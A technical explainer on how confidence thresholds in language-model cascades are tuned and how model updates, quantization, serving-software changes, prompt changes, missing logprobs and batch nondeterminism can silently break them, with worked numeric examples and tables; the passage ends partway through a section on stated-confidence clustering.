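# How model updates, quantization and prompt changes break tuned confidence thresholds

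## What is a confidence threshold, and what is it fitted to?

A confidence threshold is the minimum confidence score at which a software system will use a language model's answer. The score is a number the system attaches to the answer to indicate how likely it is to be correct. If the score is below the threshold, the system does something more expensive or more cautious instead. Developers use these thresholds because language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so the wording alone gives little warning of an error.

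Confidence thresholds are typically used in cascades, where a cheap model answers first and the system passes low-confidence questions to a stronger, more expensive model. A threshold can also trigger a search for documents, make the system decline to answer, or send the case to a person. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) suggest retrieval when the model lacks knowledge and abstention when the question itself is ambiguous. Burleigh (2026) notes in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* that educational testing has long used automated essay scorers that send low-confidence essays to human raters. Researchers study these decisions under the names selective prediction and learning to defer.

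### One question through a cascade

In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a Google developer guide, Dong (2025) has Gemini 2.5 Flash label the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as positive, negative or neutral. The model answers "Neutral" with a logprob of −0.0214. A logprob is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token it wrote (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the probability here is e^−0.0214, or 0.979.

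Dong suggests that critical applications accept a label only when its score is above some level, such as 90%. The score of 0.979 is above that level, so the system returns "Neutral". If the score had been 0.62, a cascade would have sent the same sentence to a stronger model and returned that model's label. Together AI, a company that hosts models for developers, describes using this pattern to sort email. A clear message scores about 0.99, while an ambiguous one often scores between 0.5 and 0.7, and the application can re-run the ambiguous one on a larger model.

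Cascades can have more than two stages, but the extra ones seem to add little. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, built cascades from a pool of eight models and tested them on five benchmarks. Two-model cascades beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points of accuracy on average. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model added at most 0.43 points.

Two rates describe how the gate behaves over many questions. The escalation rate is the share of questions that fall below the threshold and go on to the stronger model. The accepted-answer error rate, which papers call selective risk, is the share of wrong answers among those the threshold let through. Ahuja (2026), in *A Feasibility Condition for Confidence-Gated Tiered LLM Inference*, writes the escalation rate as

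e = s(1 − q) + fq

where q is the cheap model's accuracy, s is the share of its wrong answers that the gate escalates, and f is the share of its right answers that the gate escalates needlessly. Suppose the cheap model is right 90% of the time and the gate catches 60% of its errors while also escalating 5% of its right answers. The escalation rate is then 6% + 4.5% = 10.5%. Wrong answers that slip through amount to 4% of all questions, or about 4.5% of the accepted ones (0.04 divided by 0.895). Without the gate the error rate would have been 10%.

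### Where the score comes from

Token confidence is a score computed from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Several methods exist for computing it, and they give different scores for the same answer.

When the answer is one option from a short list, the simplest score is the probability of the chosen option. In Dong's example, the chosen label, "Neutral", has a probability of 0.979. The logprobs of the two rejected labels, −4.8219 and −5.6293, correspond to probabilities of 0.008 and 0.004. The three probabilities add up to 0.990, and the remaining 1% belongs to tokens outside the list. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) divides each probability by that sum so that the options add up to 1, which raises the score for "Neutral" to 0.988. A threshold of 0.98 would therefore escalate the answer if the score is the original probability, but accept it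 if the score is the rescaled one.

Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over the options, so a lower value means more confidence. The formula is −Σ p ln p, summed over the options. The entropy of the three rescaled labels is 0.07. An even three-way split would give 1.10, the maximum for three options.

Longer answers need a score that combines the probabilities of many tokens. For a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36, but products shrink as answers get longer, whatever their quality. The mean logprob removes this length penalty. For the same answer, it is (−0.105 − 0.223 − 0.693) / 3 = −0.34, which converts back to a probability of 0.71. Bouchard also tests the minimum token probability, here 0.5, on the idea that one doubtful token can spoil a response.

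Stated confidence, which researchers call verbalized confidence, is a score that the model writes out when asked how sure it is. Burleigh, of Khan Academy, asked small models to judge whether a student had met a marking criterion and then to answer a further question: "What is the probability that your scoring judgment is correct?" The answer is a whole number from 0 to 100. Stated confidence is appealing partly because it is available when logprobs are not. When Burleigh ran the study in early 2026, Anthropic's API did not provide logprobs, and OpenAI's did not provide them for models with reasoning switched on.

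Stated confidence scores tend to cluster. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that they were often multiples of 5%, compared with fewer than 1% of token probabilities. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three open models and found that fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5. Scores for wrong answers were also concentrated at the top of the scale.

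A third kind of score measures how often the model's answers agree when it is asked the same question several times. Ahuja describes this as the more reliable signal, but one that takes more compute as the number of samples grows.

### Calibration and discrimination

One way scores can be good is by being calibrated, which means they match how often answers are right. For example, about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), where zero is perfect. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by score, commonly ten bins of equal width. They find the gap between the average score and the accuracy in each bin, then average those gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

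Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the score's scale. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

Consider ten answers, six right and four wrong. The right ones score 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.96, and the wrong ones 0.94, 0.93, 0.92 and 0.91. Every right answer outranks every wrong one, so AUROC is 1.0. But the average score is 0.955 and the accuracy is 0.60, and since all ten answers fall in the same bin, ECE is 0.355, which is very bad. A threshold can still work perfectly on these scores, provided someone puts it in the right place:

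| Threshold | Escalation rate | Accepted-answer error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% | 40% |
| 0.925 | 20% | 25% |
| 0.95 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.975 | 70% | 0% |

An engineer who took the scores at face value and set the threshold at 0.80, expecting at most one error in five, would accept all ten answers and get four errors. Calibrated scores can also fail. If all ten answers scored 0.60, ECE would be zero, but no threshold could separate the correct answers from the errors. Wang and colleagues use the same construction to show that calibration does not guarantee discrimination.

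AUROC seems more useful for a gate with a freshly tuned cut-off than Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest. They consider it the less useful measure for deployment because a model that inflates all its scores by the same amount keeps the same AUROC. But tuning the cut-off compensates for that inflation, and the ranking, which AUROC measures, then determines how many errors the gate can catch at a given escalation rate. Calibration matters more when the cut-off is used in a setting it was not tuned for. Burleigh argues that well-calibrated values keep a stable meaning across settings, so a threshold tuned in one is more likely to transfer to another.

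### Choosing the cut-off

To tune a threshold, a developer needs a calibration set, a collection of examples with known right answers. The developer runs the cheap model, and usually the strong model too, on every example and records each score and whether each answer was right. From these records, the developer can work out what the cascade would have done at each candidate cut-off. Two cut-offs can give different results only if an observed score lies between them, so a model that only ever writes three different scores leaves very few settings to choose from.

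The best threshold depends on the aim. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) sets it to fit a budget, such as escalating 25% or 50% of inputs. *UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) chooses the threshold that reaches a target accuracy at the lowest cost. Other papers cap the error among accepted answers, in some cases with a statistical guarantee, as in *From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

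Kotte's task was to extract camera settings and equipment names from search queries in a photo management system, using 75,000 labelled queries. A model with 4 billion parameters answered first, and escalated queries went to one with 12 billion. Kotte used 22,500 queries to fit a map from raw token scores to error probabilities, which cut ECE from 0.12 to 0.03, then 15,000 others to pick the threshold, and kept 37,500 for the final test. At the target accuracy, the cascade cost 31% less than sending everything to the large model. That saving is probably overstated, because the cost formula includes only the large model for an escalated query, although the small model must already have run to produce the score. Including both would reduce the saving to about 13% on Kotte's figures.

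Burleigh's study is more telling here because Burleigh tuned three cascades on the same 2,100 marking decisions, with the same prompt and selection rule. For each cascade, Burleigh chose the cheapest threshold that kept agreement with human markers (measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement) within 0.02 of the large model's. If no threshold met that condition, Burleigh chose the one with the highest agreement among those that no other threshold beat on both cost and accuracy.

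| Small model | AUROC | ECE | Chosen threshold | Escalation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 0.042 | 0.77 | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.757 | 0.073 | 0.80 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.678 | 0.097 | 0.99 | 13% |

The thresholds for Claude Haiku and GPT nano are almost equal, but the Claude Haiku cascade escalates 7% of decisions and the GPT nano cascade escalates nearly half, largely because GPT nano understates its confidence. Gemini Flash-Lite gave only three distinct confidence values, all near 1.0, so Claude Haiku's threshold of 0.77 would escalate almost none of its decisions. Burleigh chose the thresholds on the same data used to evaluate them, and notes that a real deployment would need a separate calibration set. Cross-validation suggested that reusing the data made almost no difference in this case.

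### What the cut-off is fitted to

A tuned threshold is a single number fitted to scores from a particular combination of model, software and questions. Changing any of these can shift all the scores, reorder them or bunch them together.

The first thing a confidence threshold is fitted to is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Burleigh's three models show how far the right cut-off can differ, and Together AI warns its customers that a confidence of 0.7 does not mean the same thing from one model to another. A deployer can also change the weights without meaning to choose a different model. Distillation, for example, trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs so that it gives similar answers at lower cost. The smaller model has its own weights, and therefore its own distribution of scores.

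Quantization stores a model's numbers at lower precision, such as 4 bits instead of 16, so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run. The resulting rounding errors carry through the model's calculations and can change the token probabilities used to compute a confidence score.

The meaning of a logprob also depends partly on the serving software, which runs the model and returns its output. The *v1 guide* for vLLM, a widely used open-source server, lists a change between its two major versions. By default, the newer version returns logprobs from before the server applies temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before it picks a token. A server option returns the processed values instead. Suppose the model gives two options probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 and the temperature is 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them. The first option's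 raw score is 0.70 and its processed score is 0.84, so a threshold of 0.80 escalates the answer if it uses the raw score and accepts it if it uses the processed score.

Decoding settings can affect the score even when the server returns raw values, because they influence which tokens the model writes and therefore which probabilities are used. Kotte used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, while Burleigh ran every model at a temperature of 1.

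The prompt can greatly change token confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four question sets, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it.

Finally, the threshold depends on traffic, the mix of questions users send. Kotte observes that cut-offs that work on one workload often fail on another, and Ahuja's formula shows one reason. The earlier gate catches 60% of errors and needlessly escalates 5% of right answers. Even if those two rates stay the same, when harder questions lower the cheap model's accuracy from 90% to 80%, the escalation rate rises from 10.5% to 16% and the error rate among accepted answers roughly doubles, from 4.5% to 9.5%.

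## How can a threshold fail without any error being raised?

A threshold that no longer suits its model raises no error because the program only compares a score with the threshold, and that comparison works on scores from any model. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, warned that a threshold set by hand may become invalid when the model updates on new data, giving spam filters and ad selection as examples. The paper also criticised storing such settings as plain numbers. A stored value of 0.80 includes no record of which model's scores it suits, so the program cannot check whether that model is still in use.

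### What can move inside a score

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, set out a simple model of what happens to a score when someone replaces the language model behind it. They studied judges, which are language models that grade other work, in this case machine-learning research proposals. The algebra does not depend on what the score measures, so it also fits confidence scores. They write the score of an item x as

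s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) lists assessments of the item on several criteria. These might be soundness, evidence and novelty for a research proposal, or how familiar the subject is and how clear the question is for a confidence score. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, b is a fixed offset, and g is an increasing function that turns the total into the reported score. A new version of the model can change b, w or g.

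If only the offset b changes, every total moves by the same amount. Zhang and Yang call this an origin change. The items keep their order, so each old score corresponds to exactly one new score. The same is true if the update multiplies all the weights by one positive number c. In both cases the new score is h(old score), where

h(s) = g_new(c(g_old⁻¹(s) − b_old) + b_new)

The formula converts the old score back into a total, removes the old offset, multiplies the result by c, adds the new offset and converts the total into a new score. Moving the threshold from τ to h(τ) makes the gate accept exactly the items it accepted before. A new threshold therefore fully corrects an origin change, as long as the answers have not changed.

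An order change happens when some criteria gain weight relative to others. Take three invented questions, with familiarity and clarity as the only criteria:

| Question | Familiarity | Clarity | Total with old weights (1 and 1) | Total with new weights (0.5 and 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Question A falls from first place to last. B and C used to have the same score and now have different ones, so no formula based only on the old score can produce both new scores. Zhang and Yang prove that if the new weights are not a multiple of the old ones, and the items are varied enough, some pairs must swap places.

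A new threshold cannot undo a change in how answers are ranked, because it only sets how far down the ranking the gate accepts them. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) makes the same point about models that may decline to answer. If a correction preserves the order of the scores, the model accepts the same answers at any given acceptance rate, so their accuracy doesn't change.

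In the calibration example, escalating the bottom four of the ten answers removed all the errors. Suppose an update changes the ranking to right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong. Escalating the bottom four now leaves two errors among the six accepted answers, and the gate would have to escalate eight of the ten to remove both.

The deployer has to rescore labelled examples with the new model to find out how good the new ranking is. It may be better. Among the six judges that Zhang and Yang compared, the one that agreed best with human reviewers was a newer version that had also reordered the proposals. If the new ranking is worse, the deployer needs a different score. Rabanser and Papernot suggest averaging several models or training a separate predictor of whether an answer is right.

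The third possibility is a resolution change, in which g becomes almost flat and the scores bunch together. An increasing function preserves the order of the scores however flat it is, but a model writes out only a few digits of each score. If three answers would score 0.957, 0.959 and 0.960 and the model states whole percentages, all three become 96%. If all ten answers in the example had the same score, no threshold could separate them, and picking six at random would not help, since on average 40% of those would be wrong.

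Milder bunching of confidence scores also limits a gate. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave three distinct confidence values, and Burleigh found no threshold that brought a cascade with it as the small model close to the large model's accuracy. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that tied scores can also make a cascade's actual escalation rate differ from its target. Zhang and Yang advise withholding a collapsed judge. A cascade could perhaps keep the new model's answers but take confidence scores from another source, such as token probabilities instead of stated percentages.

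Real updates can combine these changes, and nobody can observe the criteria or weights directly. Zhang and Yang say they can identify the kind of change from their data, but not its cause inside the model.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model chooses between two labels. Its margin m is the gap between the raw scores, or logits, that it gives to the chosen label and the other one. The probability of the chosen label is

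p = sigmoid(m) = 1 / (1 + e^−m)

With a threshold of 0.80, m must reach ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.386 for the gate to accept the answer.

If an update multiplies every margin by 1.5 and leaves every answer unchanged, an old margin of 1.386 / 1.5 = 0.924 is enough to pass, so answers that used to score 0.716 now pass. If the update multiplies margins by 0.8 instead, an answer needs an old margin of 1.733, which corresponds to an old score of 0.850.

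Suppose that, of 10,000 questions, 2,000 had old scores below 0.716, 1,000 from 0.716 to 0.80, 1,000 from 0.80 to 0.85, and 6,000 above 0.85. To count the errors, we assume that the old scores were calibrated, that they were spread evenly within each of the two middle bands, and that the top 6,000 averaged 0.95.

| | Before the update | Margins × 1.5 | Margins × 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old score needed to pass | 0.800 | 0.716 | 0.850 |
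| Questions escalated | 3,000 (30%) | 2,000 (20%) | 4,000 (40%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 475 | 717 | 300 |
| Accepted-answer error rate | 6.8% | 9.0% | 5.0% |
| Threshold that accepts the original 7,000 | 0.80 | 0.889 | 0.752 |

With the larger margins, the gate accepts 1,000 more answers. Based on their old scores, between 20% and 28.4% of these are wrong, so the update adds 200 to 284 accepted errors, or 242 if the scores are evenly spread. The increase in errors that reach users is smaller, because the strong model would have got some of these questions wrong too. If it would have missed 10% of the 1,000, the net increase is 142.

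People also can't spot the problem by reading the new scores. An answer that used to score 0.758 now scores 0.847 but is no more likely to be right.

With the smaller margins, the gate escalates 1,000 more questions. The cheap model had answered about 825 of them correctly. The system accepts about 175 fewer wrong answers, but it calls the strong model a third more often.

Both shifts preserve the order of the scores, so the thresholds in the last row undo them exactly. The order is only guaranteed to hold with two options; with more, multiplying all the logits by the same number can change it. Suppose one answer has a single rival with a margin of 1, and another has three rivals, each with a margin of 2. Their probabilities are 0.731 and 0.711. After multiplication by 1.5 they are 0.818 and 0.870, so the second answer now scores higher. Rabanser and Papernot describe this effect in temperature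 scaling, a common correction that divides all the logits by one number. In their image-classification tests, temperature scaling barely changed how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones, so this reordering is probably a minor problem.

### Why nobody notices

A model with a broken score can keep producing normal-looking output. One of Zhang and Yang's judges gave nearly every proposal the same score, yet all 252 replies they audited had the correct format and the written reasons were specific to each proposal, so a check for malformed replies would have found nothing.

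Monitors of AI services seem to miss many incidents. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined incidents at Microsoft up to February 2024. People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. Part of that difference may come from immaturity, since nearly half of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview. Users often found the incidents in which a model gave bad output. One monitor in the study raised an alarm when more than 4% of calls failed within an hour, so it would miss a misplaced threshold, which does not make any call fail.

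Testing the new model before the switch may not help either. Developers usually compare its accuracy on a benchmark with the old model's, but accuracy doesn't depend on confidence scores, so it can rise while the threshold stops working. Sculley and colleagues warned that even an improvement to a signal can harm the system that uses it, and gave the example of silently correcting a miscalibrated signal. If a vendor corrected the overconfident scores in the ten-answer example so that they ran from 0.40 to 0.80, the old threshold of 0.95 would escalate all ten answers.

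Even a vendor that tests its own product for weeks can miss a change in answer quality. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that Anthropic added to the coding tool's prompt in April 2026 to shorten replies. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions. After users complained about the product, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. Developers routinely test answer quality, but few are likely to test a confidence threshold as thoroughly.

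Once the system is running, errors accumulate among the accepted answers, which get no second check unless a person labels them. Escalated questions get a second answer from the strong model, and a disagreement between the two answers can reveal a mistake. Small spot checks of accepted answers are too noisy to help much. In the worked example, a check of 100 accepted answers would find about seven errors before the update and nine after it, a difference that could easily be chance.

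### Hidden errors and hidden costs

A threshold can fail in either direction. When confidence scores rise, the gate accepts more wrong answers and escalates fewer queries, so the bill falls. The deployer may take the lower escalation rate as a sign that the new cheap model is better. That inference is reasonable and sometimes correct, so the escalation rate alone cannot show whether the threshold has failed.

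When confidence scores fall, the system spends more on answers that are usually as good as before or better, so users have no reason to complain. The deployer can attribute the higher bill to more traffic or harder questions. If the gate sends cases to people instead of a stronger model, the queue for human review gets longer.

In the extreme case, the cheap model adds cost without any benefit. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) reports this in a cascade whose first stage was Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. The system sampled 16 answers per question and accepted the small model's answer only if the samples narrowed the possibilities to one. On some benchmarks the small model was too uncertain for this ever to happen, so the cascade escalated every question and ran both models each time. On one of them, it reached 45.7% accuracy, compared with 51.0% for the strong model alone. The accuracy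 loss came from a cautious rule for choosing the final answer. A simpler rule would have recovered it, but the cost of running the small model would have remained. No update was involved here, but an update could cause the same failure in a working cascade by pushing all its scores below the cut-off.

Of the two failures, hidden errors are probably the more dangerous, because companies measure spending automatically and have to pay someone to measure correctness.

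### When the score disappears

A gate can also fail because the score it checks has disappeared. tianpan.co's *The Logprobs Field Your Provider Removed That Broke Your Confidence Router Silently* (2026) describes a system that failed in both directions. The blog post does not name the company, so it is best read as an illustration.

During a brief outage, the provider returned some responses without logprobs. The program treated a missing score as low confidence and escalated every request, which quadrupled spending. The team then changed the program to treat a missing score as high confidence. A year later, the provider removed logprobs from the team's service plan. Requests still succeeded and returned valid responses, but the program counted every answer as confident and escalated nothing for six weeks. Costs looked good, and the regular tests contained too few hard questions to reveal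 the problem, so the team didn't find out until a customer complained.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a service that lets developers use the Claude API through software written for OpenAI's. The service ignores requests for logprobs and always leaves that field of the response empty. According to the documentation, it silently ignores most unsupported settings instead of returning an error. A developer who pointed an existing cascade at Claude this way would get normal answers but no logprobs.

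Upgrading to a newer model from the same vendor can have the same effect. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, the developer J_Kvt reported that logprobs worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with newer models. A reply on Google's forum confirmed that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intended.

Sometimes the scores vanish for only some requests. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user sent GPT-5.1 the same request twice, the second time with a setting that forces the answer into a fixed format. The first response contained nine logprobs and the second contained none. GPT-4.1 returned logprobs even with that setting on. Developers who use a model to classify text often want both a fixed format and a confidence score.

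Missing logprobs may also coincide with bad answers. Users in another thread on the forum, *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response*, found that logprobs tended to be missing when prompts were long. One user had asked a model to score large batches of public comments. When the logprobs were missing, the model also gave inconsistent scores and scored comments that did not exist. A gate that treated missing logprobs as high confidence would have accepted those answers. OpenAI staff first told developers to treat an empty field as a valid response, and later said a fix was coming but gave no date.

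A threshold can start failing silently after a developer fixes a visible error. According to a post in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, several GPT-5 models reject any request for logprobs with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". The obvious fix is to stop requesting logprobs. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* did so after switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, and asked what else could serve as a confidence score. If the developer keeps the old threshold check and the code fills in a default for missing scores, the check runs on that default without raising an error.

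The default can also be accidental. Some programs compute confidence by adding up the logprobs and converting the total to a probability. The sum of an empty list is 0, and e^0 is 1, so an answer with no logprobs gets a perfect score. Other programs take the mean. NumPy, a widely used Python library, returns NaN ("not a number") for the mean of an empty list and issues only a warning. Every less-than or greater-than comparison with NaN is false. A gate that escalates when the score is below 0.80 will therefore accept the answer, while a gate that accepts when the score is at least 0.80 will escalate it, even though the two rules give the same result for every real score.

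In a pull request to lightspeed-evaluation, an open-source tool for testing AI systems, x86girl (2026) reported that the program silently changed missing scores to 0.0, so a judge call that had failed because of a timeout or an exhausted quota looked like a genuine low score. In a cascade, a score of zero would always send the question to the strong, more expensive model. The proposed fix logs a warning but still records the score as zero.

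## How steady are the scores when nothing has been deliberately changed?

Confidence scores can vary even when the model, prompt and settings stay the same. A deployer who doesn't know how large this variation is can't tell whether an update caused a shift that follows it. Token confidence varies often, but usually by very little. Stated confidence clusters at a few round numbers, so when it changes, it tends to change by a lot.

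### Why the same request can return different logprobs

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

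A language model computes its logits from sums of thousands of products. A GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large models, divides this work among many cores. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the division depends on other people's requests, because servers save time by processing several requests together in a batch. In a large batch, each core can add up whole sums by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum into parts and combines them at the end. Splitting the sums changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. The small differences then spread through the model's layers and from one token to the next, as *LLM-42* (2026) describes.

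The same request can get different logprobs at busy and quiet times because the number of requests batched together changes. Thinking Machines Lab found that the result for a single row of a matrix multiplication changed when the lab computed it alone instead of in a large batch. When the lab repeated one multiplication 1,000 times, it got exactly the same result each time, so the common explanation that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order seems to be wrong for language models. A deployer who reruns a test file in identical batches may see no variation and wrongly conclude that live scores are just as steady.

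Hardware and software also affect the scores, because they determine which kernels run (a kernel is a small program for one GPU operation). *Detent* (2026) found that two versions of an attention kernel, differing only in the size of the blocks they processed, gave different values for 31 of 32 logprobs. But *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that some changes in batch size left the logprobs exactly the same, probably because the software adds numbers in the same order for whole groups of batch sizes.

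### How large the differences are

The most useful measurements come from Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 500 questions, keeping the weights the same throughout, and compared the probabilities for the first token of each answer. They measured the differences by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the token probabilities. No single token's probability can change by more than this distance.

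| What changed | Average total variation distance | Questions whose top token changed |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size, from 1 to 50 | 0.011 | 1.0% |
| Serving software, from Hugging Face Transformers to vLLM | 0.012 | 1.0% |
| Number format, from FP32 to FP16 | 0.001 | 0.6% |
| Number format, from FP32 to BF16 | 0.010 | 1.8% |
| Attention kernel, in FP32 | 0.000003 | 0% |
| Attention kernel, in BF16 | 0.072 | 8.0% |

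FP32 is a 32-bit number format, and FP16 and BF16 are 16-bit formats. BF16 covers a wider range of numbers than FP16 but rounds about eight times more coarsely. The first two rows of the table used BF16. When Wu and Xu changed both the software and the batch size in FP16, the average distance was only 0.0015, so the number format largely determines how much such changes affect the scores. The study covers one model, one type of GPU and short questions, and larger models or longer prompts may behave differently.

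A difference of 0.011 has little effect on a gate's escalation rate. In the earlier worked example, 30% of the 10,000 invented questions scored below the threshold of 0.80. If every score moved by 0.011, half of them up and half down, about 65 questions would rise above the threshold and 110 would fall below it, raising the escalation rate to about 30.5%. By comparison, the update that multiplied the margins by 1.5 changed the rate by 10 points. Real scores near 0.80 may move somewhat more than the average, since probabilities close to 1 have little room to move and so lower the average.

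The changed top tokens are less worrying than they look, at least for one-token answers. Compared with the FP32 reference, the FP16 runs and the BF16 runs with the standard attention kernel changed the top token only when the two leading logits were within 0.25 of each other. The top token's probability is then at most 1 / (1 + e^−0.25), or about 0.56. A gate with a threshold of 0.80 would escalate such an answer whichever token ranked first.

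In longer answers, one different token can change the text that follows. Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a 235-billion-parameter model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A score computed from all the tokens in an answer would cover different words in different runs.

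Customers of hosted models face all these sources of variation at once. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether customers can detect a provider secretly substituting a cheaper model. The researchers compared logprobs from the same model on Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs, and in different versions of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers. The logprobs differed even among the first few tokens. The researchers also sent 100 questions to several commercial services and to their own copies of two models, always taking the most likely token. The services' outputs never exactly matched the local ones. The paper plots the logprob differences without averaging them, so Wu and Xu's figures are a better guide to their size.

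### Removing the variation

Developers who run their own models can remove the effect of batch size with batch-invariant kernels, which always add a request's numbers in the same order. When Thinking Machines Lab used them, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The kernels were slower, however, and in a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

That slowdown is probably shrinking. *Detent* presents a system for batch-invariant serving at close to normal speed, and *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) makes batch invariance a test that AI-written kernels must pass before a developer accepts them. But *DiFR* (2025) notes that batch-invariant kernels give identical results only while the model, software and device stay the same. A cascade that spreads its traffic over two types of GPU would still have two slightly different sets of scores.

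### How answer length changes the scale

The effect of rounding also depends on how the system combines token probabilities. Suppose each logprob in a 100-token answer has an independent error of about 0.03. The errors partly cancel, so the error in the sum is about 0.03 × √100 = 0.3, which changes the product of the probabilities by about 35%. The error in the mean logprob is about 0.003. A score based on the least likely token has only that token's error, about 0.03.

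Answer length shifts the scores much more. If every token has a probability of 0.95, the product of the token probabilities is 0.77 for a five-token answer and 0.36 for a 20-token one, so a threshold of 0.60 would accept the first and escalate the second. A shift in traffic toward longer answers would therefore raise the escalation rate even if the token probabilities stayed the same. A threshold on the mean logprob avoids this problem.

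However, averaging logprobs over tokens can make a score worse at finding errors. *UMAS* (2026) studied teams of AI agents and found that text length alone predicted whether the final answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.66. Using per-token averages instead of total logprobs in the UMAS score lowered its AUROC. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) warns that averaging can introduce a new length bias. A developer may have to choose between a total that ranks answers better and an average whose threshold is less sensitive to changes in length.

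Systems can calculate token scores in other ways. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) describes TokenSAR, a weighted average that gives more relevant tokens more influence. Some systems use only the first token. Kim and Kang compared first-token scores with a length-adjusted average for the same answers, under the prompt that had produced them. The choice changed the token score's ECE by 0.060 and its AUROC by 0.026 on average, so it affects both the scale of the scores and how they rank answers.

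Rescaling can also make one answer's score depend on the other answers. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) clips extreme total logprobs, then converts the totals to a scale from 0 to 1 with min-max normalisation. This method usually gives the lowest value in a set a score of 0 and the highest a score of 1. An answer with a total of −2 scores 0.80 if the set runs from −10 to 0, but 0.90 if it runs from −20 to 0. If a system recalculates the range for each new set of questions, its scores will therefore shift while the threshold stays fixed.

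### Stated confidence bunches on round numbers

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to give a whole-number confidence score from 0 to 100 after each answer. The questions came from three standard datasets: 1,000 from MMLU (general knowledge), 1,319 from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 817 from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its responses.

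| Model | Commonest value | Share of responses | Accuracy at that value | Share of the three commonest values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 92.1% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 78.2% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 90.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68.4% of its answers a score of 100, and about a fifth of those were wrong. Even a threshold of 1.00 accepts every answer with that score, so a gate can escalate at most 31.6% of answers unless it escalates all of them.

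In an invented example loosely based on LLaMA-4-Maverick, 10 of 100 answers have a stated confidence of 80, 16 have 85, 36 have 90, 26 have 95 and 12 have 100. The gate escalates any answer whose stated confidence is below the threshold.

| Threshold | Escalation rate |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% |
| 0.81 to 0.85 | 10% |
| 0.86 to 0.90 | 26% |
| 0.91 to 0.95 | 62% |
| 0.96 to 1.00 | 88% |

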